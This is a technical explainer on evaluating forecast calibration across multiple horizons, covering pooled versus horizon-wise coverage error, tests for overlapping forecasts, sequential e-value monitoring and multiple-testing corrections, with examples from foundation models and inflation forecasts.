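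The smaller of A and B is the amount of over-coverage that under-coverage cancels. This amount is doubled because each point of over-coverage cancels a point of under-coverage, and both are missing from the pooled result. For the interval errors in the example, A and B are both 16 points, so the gap is 2 × 16 / 4 = 8 points.

The formula also shows that the gap depends only on errors of opposite sign, so it can be zero even when calibration differs greatly between horizons. The table compares the forecaster in the example with three others who issue 80% intervals.

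| Coverage at horizons 1, 2, 3, 4 (%) | Pooled error | Average error | Worst error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92, 84, 76, 68 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 92, 84, 76, 60 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 80, 76, 72, 68 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 68, 68, 68, 68 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The forecaster in the third row is calibrated one step ahead and clearly overconfident four steps ahead, but has no gap because none of the errors is positive. The forecaster in the last row is overconfident at every horizon and also has no gap. A large gap is therefore a reason to look at the separate horizons, but they are worth checking even when the gap is small.

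### How much pooling hides in practice

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), Thomas Decker and Volker Tresp calculated all four figures for 14 time series foundation models. They used the short-term forecasting tasks from *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark built from 23 datasets in seven domains, including energy, transport, sales and healthcare. These tasks come in 55 configurations. Each configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency, so hourly and daily versions of the same traffic data count separately.

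All the models forecast the same periods, and Decker and Tresp didn't fine-tune any of them on these datasets. Some models may still have been pretrained on part of the data, because Aksu and colleagues report that the pretraining data of several, including Chronos and Moirai, partly overlap with the benchmark. To compare models with different kinds of output, Decker and Tresp reduced every forecast to the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. For models that output only simulated paths, they drew 100 paths and computed the quantiles from those. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the 55 configurations.

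| Model | Pooled PCE | Average PCE | Worst-horizon PCE | Average above pooled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.158 | 60% |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 59% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.154 | 39% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 43% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.194 | 21% |
| Sundial-Base | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 14% |

Over all 14 models, the mean pooled PCE was 0.069 and the mean average PCE was 0.097, which is 40% higher. The horizon gap was similar for every model, between 0.021 and 0.033, so pooling understated PCE by the largest proportion for the best-calibrated models. Adler and colleagues suggest a rough scale for PCE, and their formula also pools all the forecast steps. On that scale, Moirai-Large is good when pooled (below 0.05) but poor at its worst horizon (above 0.15).

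The pooled error was smaller than the average error in 98% of the 770 pairs of model and configuration. This is weak evidence that pooling hides miscalibration, because the pooled error can never be larger than the average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would nearly always have a smaller pooled error, since chance pushes coverage up at some horizons and down at others. With 150 independent forecasts at each of 12 horizons, such a forecaster would have an average PCE of about 0.03 and a pooled PCE of about 0.01. That gap of 0.02 is not far below the gaps that Decker and Tresp measured, although many of their datasets were much larger. Their significance test provides better evidence, since 82% of the gaps it could assess were too large to attribute to chance alone.

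### Hourly traffic in Seattle

Decker and Tresp's clearest example of cancellation is Moirai-Small on hourly traffic speeds. *Traffic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) reports that the data cover all of 2015 and come from 323 sensor stations on four freeways around Seattle. Each forecast covers the next 48 hours. Moirai-Small's pooled PCE was 0.008, which looks almost perfect, but its average PCE across horizons was 0.098, about twelve times as large. Pooling had cancelled about nine-tenths of the horizon-wise error. At single horizons, the coverage errors reached 38 percentage points.

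An error of 38 points is too large to attribute to a small sample. *Chronos-2* (2026) lists 19 forecast windows for this task, or about 6,100 forecasts at each horizon across the 323 stations. These forecasts aren't independent, because the stations share the same weather and rush hours. But even if all the stations behaved identically, leaving only 19 independent cases, the standard error of the coverage would be at most about 11 points.

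These errors follow the hour of day, not the distance ahead. The benchmark's design makes the two hard to tell apart, because its 48-hour forecast windows run back to back and each horizon therefore always falls on the same hour. But if the distance ahead caused the errors, we would expect them to build up or fade over the two days, and they didn't.

An evaluator could stagger the origins so that forecasts start at every hour of the day. If the errors depend only on the hour, each horizon would then contain the same mixture of good and bad hours, and the errors would cancel within each horizon. The average PCE would fall to about the pooled 0.008, apart from chance, although the forecasts would be no better. The errors showed up horizon by horizon only because the benchmark tied the horizon to the hour. Staggering the origins is still the right way to isolate the effect of distance, but the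 evaluator should then also calculate coverage separately for each hour. Someone who uses the intervals to plan for five o'clock traffic faces the full error at that hour, whatever time the forecast was made.

### The case for pooling

The best argument for pooling is that it gives a larger sample. With 60 forecasts at each horizon, the standard error of an 80% coverage figure is about 5 points, so an evaluator could easily mistake noise for a difference between horizons. Pooling 12 such horizons would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points if all 720 forecasts were independent. The actual gain is smaller, sometimes much smaller, because forecasts of nearby periods tend to have correlated errors.

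Sometimes pooling is the only option. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) evaluates a 14-day epidemic forecast made on a single date, 17 July 2022, for four age groups. Each group has only one outcome per horizon, so the coverage at any horizon can only be 0% or 100%. Pooled over the 14 days, the 95% intervals captured 93% of outcomes for people aged 25 to 44 and 79% for those aged 45 to 64. The difference is two days (13 hits against 11), and the study advises caution because the sample is so small. The sample is also weaker than 14 separate forecasts would be, since all the outcomes come from the same fortnight. The pooled percentage can't show how the method would do on another date.

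Pooling also keeps comparisons manageable. Aksu and colleagues tested 17 models on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length, which gives more than 1,600 results per measure even without separating the horizons. They condensed these into an average rank for each model. The ranks use CRPS, which is never negative, so its values can't cancel as signed coverage errors do. But the horizons with the largest errors can still dominate a CRPS average.

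If the aim is only to rank models over many datasets, pooling PCE may do little harm. In Decker and Tresp's results, the pooled and average PCE give the same best three models and worst five, in the same order. Ranking by worst-horizon PCE changes the order more. Moirai-Large drops from first to eighth, while TabPFN-TS rises from ninth to joint third. I would not read much into these changes, because the differences among the first eight models are smaller than the standard error of each model's figure.

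Pooling also hides little when the errors are similar at all horizons. Sundial's 80% intervals captured only 40% of outcomes, and its pooled PCE was already the worst of the 14. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) gives a milder example from simulations with another foundation model, TimesFM-3. The 80% intervals from TimesFM-3 captured 79% of outcomes one step ahead and 81% over all 12 steps, so separating the horizons would have added little. But errors can cancel across any grouping, not only across horizons, and pooling did hide differences among the simulated series. The simulations used nine kinds of artificial series at several lengths, and coverage in individual combinations ranged from 58% to 92%.

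An evaluator can't know whether the errors are alike across horizons without calculating them separately, which weakens the case for pooling. Separate calculation takes no extra data, because the table of forecasts already has a column for the horizon. It makes sense to plot the signed errors by horizon first, and to pool only if they look similar or the sample is too small to tell. If the sample is too small, the evaluator should say that the pooled figure could hide differences between horizons.

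### Why the worst horizon looks worse in longer forecasts

The worst-horizon PCE has the opposite fault to the pooled PCE, because it can make a well-calibrated forecaster look poorly calibrated. Measured coverage varies by chance at every horizon, and the worst-horizon PCE takes only the largest error. That error tends to grow with the number of horizons.

The table is for a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 150 independent forecasts at each horizon. In half of such evaluations, the worst coverage error for the 80% intervals would exceed the figure given.

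| Number of horizons | Median worst error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 6.2 |
| 48 | 8.0 |

The worst error rises more slowly with the number of horizons if errors at neighbouring horizons are correlated, as they usually are, because those horizons then act like fewer separate ones. A worst error of 8 points would still be unremarkable for a 48-hour forecast but rather suspicious for a single-period forecast. Worst-horizon errors are therefore comparable only between forecasters with the same horizons and similar samples.

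The same caution applies to the results for longer tasks. For 21 configurations, Decker and Tresp compared short, medium and long forecasts:

| Task | Average number of horizons | Pooled PCE | Average PCE | Worst-horizon PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| Medium | 491 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Long | 737 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

The worst-horizon error more than doubled, and the horizon gap rose from 0.017 to 0.047. Calibration may well have worsened, since the pooled error rose too. But part of the increase is probably noise, because the long tasks have many more horizons from which to pick the worst and often have fewer origins. Hourly Seattle traffic, for example, has 19 forecast windows in the short task and only two in the medium one.

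### Choosing a figure

Pooled coverage suits a user who cares only about the total number of misses. In the opening example, a firm that pays the same penalty for every miss, at any horizon, would get the 80 misses in 400 that it had planned for. Few users are in this position. A hospital that sets its staffing two weeks ahead needs to know the error at two weeks and its direction, which no summary over horizons can provide.

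The average PCE is better for someone choosing a general-purpose model without knowing which horizons will matter. But readers of a central bank's fan chart may rely on any month in it, so the bank should compare the worst-horizon PCE with the value a calibrated forecaster would typically get with the same number of horizons and forecasts.

The horizon gap is mainly useful to the people who build or correct the model. A gap too large to be due to chance means that some quantiles are too high at some horizons and too low at others, so making the same adjustment at every horizon cannot remove all of the error. To find out which correction each horizon needs, they still have to check the signed errors.

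## Testing whether an error at one horizon is more than chance

Suppose the economist has forecast inflation twelve months ahead every month for ten years, and her 90% intervals contained 80% of the 120 outcomes. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly less than once in a thousand evaluations. But the forecasts overlap, so the same shortfall can easily arise by chance.

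### Why neighbouring forecasts miss together

Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts July's inflation in January and August's in February. If July's inflation turns out far above the forecast, August's probably will too, because shocks from March to July affect both errors. Each error reflects six months of shocks, so the two have five months in common. The forecaster can't use the first error to adjust the second forecast, because nobody knows July's figure in February.

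The overlap is easy to work out if the outcome is a weighted sum of independent shocks, with weight $b_i$ on the shock from i periods ago. The best possible h-step forecast misses by the weighted sum of the last h shocks. The correlation between the errors of two such forecasts made k periods apart is therefore

$$\frac{b_0b_k + b_1b_{k+1} + \dots + b_{h-1-k}\,b_{h-1}}{b_0^2 + b_1^2 + \dots + b_{h-1}^2} \quad \text{for } k < h, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge h.$$

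In a random walk, where each shock shifts the series permanently, all the weights are equal and the correlation is 1 − k/h. For six-month forecasts, the correlation is 0.83 between errors from forecasts made one month apart, 0.17 for those five months apart, and zero beyond that. If a forecaster uses her information poorly, her errors can stay correlated for longer.

### The effective sample size

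Correlated errors produce runs of hits and runs of misses. If the intervals have nominal level C and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between hits k periods apart, the variance of the average coverage over N forecasts is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{C}_h) = \frac{C(1-C)}{N}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

This holds for a forecaster who is calibrated and whose hits are uncorrelated when they are h or more periods apart. Dividing N by the bracket gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative.

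If the economist's 120 forecasts were all independent, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points. If only the ten non-overlapping ones counted, it would be 9.5 points. The actual standard error is usually in between. It can't be above 9.5 points if hits twelve months apart are uncorrelated, because the full record consists of twelve interleaved sets of ten forecasts, and the average over all of them can't have a larger standard error than the average within one set. For a random walk with normal shocks, the standard error is about 6.5 points, the same as for 21 independent forecasts. Her shortfall of 10 points is then about one and a half standard errors.

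An evaluator who used 2.7 points anyway and tested at the usual 5% level would wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster about 40% of the time. Standard tests on the PIT have the same weakness. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between any value and the share of PITs below it, and its usual critical values assume the PITs are independent. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) note in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation* that forecasts more than one step ahead violate this assumption by construction, even if the model is right. Knüppel found that several published studies nevertheless report p-values from tests that assume independence.

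### Keeping every h-th forecast

The simplest remedy is to keep only forecasts that are h periods apart. Any test designed for one-step forecasts then applies, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate any correlations. But at a twelve-month horizon, this reduces ten years of monthly forecasts to ten forecasts. The result can also depend on the starting month, because an evaluator who starts with January keeps only forecasts about Januaries.

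The evaluator can use the rest of the data by testing all h interleaved series with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Rossi and Sekhposyan trace this advice to Diebold and colleagues and to Clements and Smith. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, warns that the resulting test is conservative however long the record is. In the economist's case, each series of ten would be tested at the 0.4% level, so an exact one-sided test would indicate overconfidence only if at least one series had five or more misses.

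Bröcker also explains why a better test is hard to derive. For one-step forecasts, the hypothesis of calibration implies most of the properties of the dependence between forecasts that the test relies on. For longer horizons it implies much less, so the test also requires assumptions about how quickly dependence fades.

### Estimating the dependence

Autocorrelation-robust standard errors use all the forecasts, with the correlations estimated from the data. For coverage, the evaluator scores each hit 1 and each miss 0, subtracts the nominal level, averages the products of deviations k periods apart, and puts these averages into the variance formula. Economists usually give less weight to longer lags, as Newey and West proposed, because the estimated variance can otherwise be negative. But the weighting also makes the standard error somewhat too small. In the random-walk example, weights that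 decline steadily over eleven lags would give about 5.8 points instead of 6.5. With only 120 forecasts, the estimate is also noisy, so I would report the non-overlapping figure of 9.5 points alongside it as a cautious upper value.

A block bootstrap instead resamples stretches of consecutive forecasts, which preserves the dependence within each stretch. Corradi and Swanson used one in 2006 to find critical values for Kolmogorov-type tests. These tests can detect any difference in the shape of the distribution, but their critical values must be recomputed for every dataset. Knüppel thought this burden explained why the tests were hardly ever used. Computing time is less of an obstacle now, but short records are still a problem because 120 forecasts contain only ten separate blocks of twelve.

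Many economists have used an adapted version of a test that Berkowitz proposed in 2001. It converts each PIT into the value with that probability below it in a standard normal distribution, so a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the forecasts are calibrated, the converted values $z_t$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Berkowitz fitted the model

$$z_t = \mu + \rho z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and tested jointly for zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. For longer horizons, practitioners drop the third condition and leave ρ free.

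In this model the correlation fades geometrically and never reaches zero, but for ideal h-step forecasts it follows the pattern of shared shocks and is zero from lag h onward. The usual critical values are therefore wrong, and more data doesn't correct them. In Knüppel's simulations of calibrated two-step forecasts, the test rejected as little as 2.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even with 1,000 forecasts. The test also checks only the mean and variance of the distribution.

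### Knüppel's raw-moments test

Knüppel proposed a test that allows for general forms of correlation and still uses standard critical values. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each PIT to $y_t = \sqrt{12}\,(\mathrm{PIT}_t - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the forecasts are calibrated.
2. Average $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and $y^4$ over the N forecasts and subtract the values expected under calibration, which are 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Call the four differences D.
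3. Estimate the covariance matrix Ω of the four series behind these averages, including their covariances across time.
4. Compute $N\,D'\,\Omega^{-1}D$ and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, reject if it exceeds 9.49.

The differences also help to show what is wrong. The first reveals bias. The second is positive if the distributions are too narrow and negative if they are too wide. In the simulations, $y^2$ averaged 1.46 when the forecaster's standard deviation was two-thirds of the correct one and 0.60 when it was 1.5 times the correct one. The test works better if Ω treats odd and even powers as uncorrelated, which they are for calibrated forecasts under a symmetry assumption.

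A test can reject calibrated forecasts too often or too rarely (a problem with its *size*), or it can miss bad ones (a lack of *power*). The rescaling in the first step greatly affects size. When Knüppel applied the four-moment test to normal-converted PITs, it rejected between 13% and 35% of calibrated forecasters with 200 forecasts. With the rescaled PITs, the recommended version never rejected more than 7.3% in the settings he tabulated, but it rejected far too rarely when the sample was small and the correlation strong (0.4% with 50 forecasts).

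Power falls sharply as the correlation rises. The table shows how often two of the tests detected a forecaster whose standard deviation was two-thirds of the correct one, so that her 80% intervals would capture only 61% of outcomes. In the strongly correlated case, each value kept 90% of the previous one. Knüppel adjusted the critical values so that each test wrongly rejected exactly 5% of calibrated forecasters.

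| Forecasts | Raw moments, independent | Raw moments, strongly correlated | Adapted Berkowitz, strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 2% | 33% |
| 100 | 92% | 1% | 55% |
| 200 | 100% | 4% | 83% |
| 500 | 100% | 62% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The comparison favours the Berkowitz test, because the simulated correlation followed exactly the pattern that the test assumes and the error was in the variance. With 200 correlated forecasts, using only the first two moments raised the raw-moments test's detection rate from 4% to 34%, still well below that of the Berkowitz test. The four-moment version is better at finding errors of shape. With 100 independent forecasts, it detected 82% of forecasters whose distribution had the right mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis but the wrong shape, while the Berkowitz test detected 12%.

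I would use the four-moment test when the horizon is short or the record has several hundred forecasts. With a short record and a long horizon, the adapted Berkowitz test is more likely to find a problem, but I would treat a rejection with some caution. Without the adjusted critical values, the test wrongly rejected 9% of calibrated forecasters with 50 strongly correlated forecasts.

### Monitoring forecasts as they come in

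All these tests require the evaluator to fix the end of the sample in advance. A central bank is more likely to check its forecasts every month and test them when something seems wrong, which invalidates the p-value. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to evaluate a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. Testing at once would make the end of the sample depend on the data, but if she waits, the bias may reverse and the PIT histogram for the full year may look flat.

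They propose *e-values* instead, which are never negative and average at most one if the forecasts are calibrated. You can think of an e-value as the money you end up with after betting one unit against the forecaster. If she is calibrated, the chance of ending with 20 units or more is at most one in 20. A large e-value is therefore evidence against her, and its reciprocal can serve as a cautious p-value.

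The method places a new bet on each forecast. It fits a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, to the earlier PITs and multiplies the stake by the height of the fitted curve at the new PIT. If earlier PITs clustered near 0 and 1, the curve is U-shaped, and the stake grows when the next PIT is extreme. For example, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½ multiplies the stake by 3.2 if the next PIT is 0.99 and by 0.64 if it is 0.5. Every beta curve has an average height of one, so the bet is fair if PITs are uniform.

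For one-step forecasts, the evaluator multiplies the results together and can check the product as often as she likes. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

At longer horizons, the next bet comes due before the last one has settled. The method therefore splits the forecasts into h interleaved series. At twelve months, the January forecasts form one series, the February forecasts another, and so on. Within a series, each outcome is known before the next bet begins. The evaluator multiplies the results within each series and averages the h products:

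$$e_t = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\;\prod_{s \in \text{series } k,\; s \le t} E_s.$$

At any date fixed in advance, this average is a valid e-value. But an evaluator who stops as soon as it looks high may be using news that also affects bets still open in the other series. To allow for this, Arnold and colleagues take the highest value each product has reached so far, average these peaks, and reject only if the average reaches

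$$\frac{e\,\log h}{\alpha},$$

where α is the significance level, e is Euler's number (about 2.718) and log is the natural logarithm. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the same threshold for forecasts of several quantities at once. At h = 12, e log h is 6.75, so at the 5% level the averaged evidence must reach about 135 instead of 20.

| Horizon (months) | US inflation forecasts in each series | Evidence needed at 5% | Evidence needed at 1% |
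|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | about 156 | 60 | 299 |
| 6 | about 78 | 97 | 487 |
| 12 | about 38 | 135 | 675 |

The shorter series weakens the test more than the higher threshold does. If a bet typically gains 3% a round, one unit grows to about a million units in 470 rounds but only to about 3 units in 38 rounds.

### Inflation forecasts in three economies

Grob and colleagues applied this method in August 2026 to nine models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The table gives the highest value the averaged evidence reached for three of them. The vector autoregression is the version with the Minnesota prior, which pulls each series towards a forecast from its own past. The rolling mean is the average of the last 20 months.

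| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needed to reject at 5%* | *20* | *60* | *97* | *135* |
| US: ARIMA | 18,200 | 78 | 32 | 6 |
| US: vector autoregression | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| US: rolling mean | 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 3,530 |
| Euro area: ARIMA | 200 | 110 | 200 | 205,000 |
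| Euro area: vector autoregression | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>70</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> |
| Euro area: rolling mean | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2,040 | 96 | 5 |
| Switzerland: ARIMA | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Switzerland: vector autoregression | 203 | 1.0 | 30 | 3,640 |
| Switzerland: rolling mean | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 12,100 | 11 | 9 |

The formal rule averages the peaks of the separate series, and that average can be somewhat higher than these figures. The difference matters only in close cases, such as the euro-area rolling mean at six months.

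The vector autoregressions failed most clearly. In the United States, the evidence against them jumped at every horizon during the financial crisis of 2008–2009. In the euro area, it did so during the inflation surge of 2021–2022, and one version had crossed the threshold at the three-month horizon by mid-2021. In Switzerland, they failed at one month during the financial crisis and at twelve months during the pandemic, but showed no problem at three months.

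The simpler models had more limited failures. Most of the evidence against the US ARIMA model at one month came from the 1990s. The euro-area ARIMA model looked calibrated at one month until the pandemic. The dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors, failed at all four horizons in the euro area. The evidence against its one-month forecasts there stayed near 1 for most of the sample, then rose from late 2022 to about 10<sup>7</sup>. In Switzerland, neither the dynamic factor model nor ARIMA came close to rejection at any horizon. The distributional random forest, a machine-learning method, failed there only at one month, mainly because its distributions were too wide.

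Temporary failures like these can disappear in a test of the whole sample. For the euro-area dynamic factor model at one month, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.82. The test is fair at one month, but at longer horizons Grob and colleagues still report p-values from its standard version, which assumes independence. I would therefore give little weight to its longer-horizon rejections, such as that of the Swiss rolling mean at twelve months (p = 0.004).

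The evidence can fall even if the forecasts haven't improved. The US dynamic factor model's one-month distributions were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The evidence fell in the second period because the method's bets were still based on the earlier error. The exercise was also a simulation using 2025 versions of the data, so a bank running the test at the time might have seen slightly different figures.

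### When a test does not reject

In all three economies, the evidence against the rolling mean shrinks steadily as the horizon grows. As with the US ARIMA model, this may be because the test loses power. The problem is clear in another of Grob and colleagues' models, which uses the last 20 monthly inflation figures as its forecast distribution, so about 10% of outcomes should fall outside the range of those figures. In Switzerland, 51% did at twelve months, yet the evidence peaked at 35, below the 135 required.

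Knüppel ran into the same difficulty with monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the dollar. The forecasts were normal distributions centered on no change, with a width based on the previous eight years of errors. There were 385 forecasts at each horizon.

| Horizon (months) | Average of $y$ (0 if calibrated) | Average of $y^2$ (1 if calibrated) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
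| 2 | −0.04 | 0.88 | 0.027 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.88 | 0.039 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.197 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.166 |

The test rejects at two and three months but not at four and five. Yet at five months the distributions are too wide by nearly as much as at two, and the bias is larger. Knüppel suggests that the stronger correlation at longer horizons may have reduced the test's power.

A test at a long horizon often fails to reject calibration only because there is too little data. An evaluator can check this by calculating how large an error the test could have detected. Suppose the true coverage of the economist's 90% intervals is only 80% twelve months ahead. In the random-walk example, a two-sided 5% test with the correct standard error would detect this error a little over a third of the time with her 120 forecasts. She would need about 500 monthly forecasts, about 42 years' worth, to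 detect it 80% of the time. If the forecasts were independent, 120 would be enough to detect it about 90% of the time. It is therefore better to report the measured coverage at each horizon with its standard error than to report only that the forecasts passed. An evaluator who tests many horizons must also allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

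## Judging all horizons together

An evaluator who tests twelve horizons at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each. If the tests were independent, a forecaster who is calibrated at every horizon would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>) of failing at least one. Tests at neighbouring horizons share most of their outcomes, so the true figure is usually lower, but it falls to 5% only if all twelve tests always agree.

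A forecaster who passes the calibration check at every horizon may still be unreliable for someone who needs all twelve months to be right. If each month's interval contains the outcome 90% of the time, all twelve intervals can contain their outcomes together far less often.

### Correcting for the number of tests

A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of horizons, so an evaluator with twelve horizons tests each at 0.42%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. The correction would remove both rejections in Knüppel's exchange-rate example, because the smaller of the two p-values was 0.027 and the limit for four horizons is 0.0125.

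Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as often. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests. If that test rejects, one fewer horizon could still produce a false alarm, so the limit for the next p-value is slightly higher. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit.

The two corrections differ in an example from *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2023). The paper tests forecasts of US output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate for the current quarter and the next four. The forecasts come from a vector autoregression with constant parameters, and the outcomes cover 1965 to 2019.

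| Horizon (quarters) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni rejects at four horizons and Holm at all five.

Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated. A bootstrap of the largest deviation avoids this by accounting for the correlation. The evaluator divides the coverage error at each horizon by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. She then resamples random blocks of consecutive target periods, keeping the forecasts from all horizons for each period together. For each resample, she measures the change in coverage from the original sample at each horizon, again in standard errors, and records the largest absolute change. The limit for every horizon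 is the value that 5% of these largest changes exceed.

For twelve independent tests, that limit would be about 2.86 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's. It would be about 2.4 if the correlation between any two tests were 0.9, and the usual 1.96 if all the tests were perfectly correlated. As with any block bootstrap, the result is less reliable if the record is short.

### A joint regression test

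Small errors at many horizons may add up to strong evidence of miscalibration even if no test at any one horizon rejects. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, propose a test that adds them up. The test extends a regression that Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969 for forecasts of the mean.

For each horizon h and level τ, the evaluator fits a quantile regression of the outcomes on the predicted quantiles:

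$$\tau\text{-quantile of } y_{t+h} = \alpha_h(\tau) + \beta_h(\tau)\,q_{t,h}(\tau).$$

If the forecasts are calibrated given their own predicted values, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. The test therefore checks a linear version of quantile-conditioned calibration, which is more than coverage. With N forecasts, the statistic is

$$U = N\sum_{h}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\hat\alpha_h(\tau)^2 + \big(\hat\beta_h(\tau)-1\big)^2\Big].$$

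A standard joint test would also need the covariances of all the coefficients. Twelve horizons and three levels give 72 coefficients, and their covariance matrix has 2,628 distinct entries. Fosten and colleagues avoid estimating this matrix by resampling blocks of target periods, keeping all horizons and levels together. They recompute U in each resample, using each coefficient's distance from its original estimate, and reject calibration if the original U exceeds 95% of these values.

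Fosten and colleagues simulated series in which each value kept 60% of the previous one, but the forecaster believed it kept 80%. This is a serious error, since her 50% intervals one step ahead would capture only 38% of outcomes. When they tested four horizons and three levels together, with blocks of four periods, they detected the error 79% of the time with 120 forecasts and 97% with 240. They wrongly rejected a calibrated forecaster about 4% to 5% of the time.

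They then tested forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, one to ten trading days ahead, at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles. The forecasts came from a GARCH model, which predicts the variance of returns from recent variances and squared returns. With 2,625 forecasts per horizon, the joint p-value was 0.01. All the intercepts were negative and all the slopes were below one, because the model underestimated risk in calm markets and overestimated it in turbulent ones. For example, if the intercept were −0.5 and the slope 0.8, the true 1% quantile would be a loss of 1.3% when the model forecast a loss of 1%, and a loss of 5.3% when the model forecast a loss of 6%.

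The ten-day forecasts contributed 1,534 to the statistic and the one-day forecasts 548. Fosten and colleagues read this as stronger evidence of miscalibration at longer horizons, which is doubtful because the statistic does not divide the coefficients by their standard errors, so imprecise estimates also make large contributions. Slopes are especially imprecise when the forecasts hardly vary, as often happens at long horizons. If a long-run forecaster always issues the same value for the quantile, the regression can't determine a slope at all.

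Their second application shows how this can hide a clear fault. They forecast four monthly US series up to twelve months ahead and tested each series over all horizons, then tested all four together.

| Series | Statistic | 5% critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 18,270 | 32,453 | 0.099 |
| Core consumption prices | 14,865 | 2,792 | below 0.001 |
| Industrial production | 4,258 | 11,225 | 0.222 |
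| Employment | 872 | 2,060 | 0.308 |
| All four | 38,264 | 45,259 | 0.067 |

The evidence against the core price forecasts is very strong, but the joint test does not reject at 5% because the consumer price statistic is so noisy. A Bonferroni correction over the four series would have rejected easily. Noisy horizons can hide one bad horizon in the same way, so the largest standardised deviation is a better statistic than the sum for an evaluator who suspects a fault at a particular horizon.

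These p-values were also computed with blocks of only four months, although errors in twelve-month forecasts can stay correlated for eleven months. The simulations supporting that block length covered at most four horizons.

### Testing the horizon gap

The horizon gap needs its own test, because chance alone makes it positive even when coverage is the same at every horizon. The evaluator has to know how large a gap chance would produce in that case.

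In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, Decker and Tresp find this out by resampling whole series, such as individual traffic stations:

1. Compute coverage at each horizon and quantile level, the pooled coverage at each level, and the horizon gap.
2. Draw as many series as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement. Each brings along all its forecasts, at all horizons and levels.
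3. Recompute coverage in the new sample. At each horizon and level, subtract the original coverage and add the original pooled coverage.
4. Compute the gap from these shifted figures.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 999 artificial gaps. The p-value is one plus the number of artificial gaps at least as large as the original, divided by 1,000.

The third step removes the real differences between horizons but keeps the chance variation. Suppose 14% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile at horizon 3, and 11% did across all horizons. If the share at horizon 3 is 15% in a resample, the shifted share is 15 − 14 + 11 = 12%. The average of the artificial gaps also estimates how much of the original gap is noise.

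To check the test, Decker and Tresp simulated 40 independent series with ten forecasts each, covering 24 horizons. The table shows how often the test rejected at the 5% level for different correlations between errors at neighbouring horizons.

| Forecasts | No correlation | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Errors depend on the predicted value | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Too wide at short horizons, too narrow at long ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |

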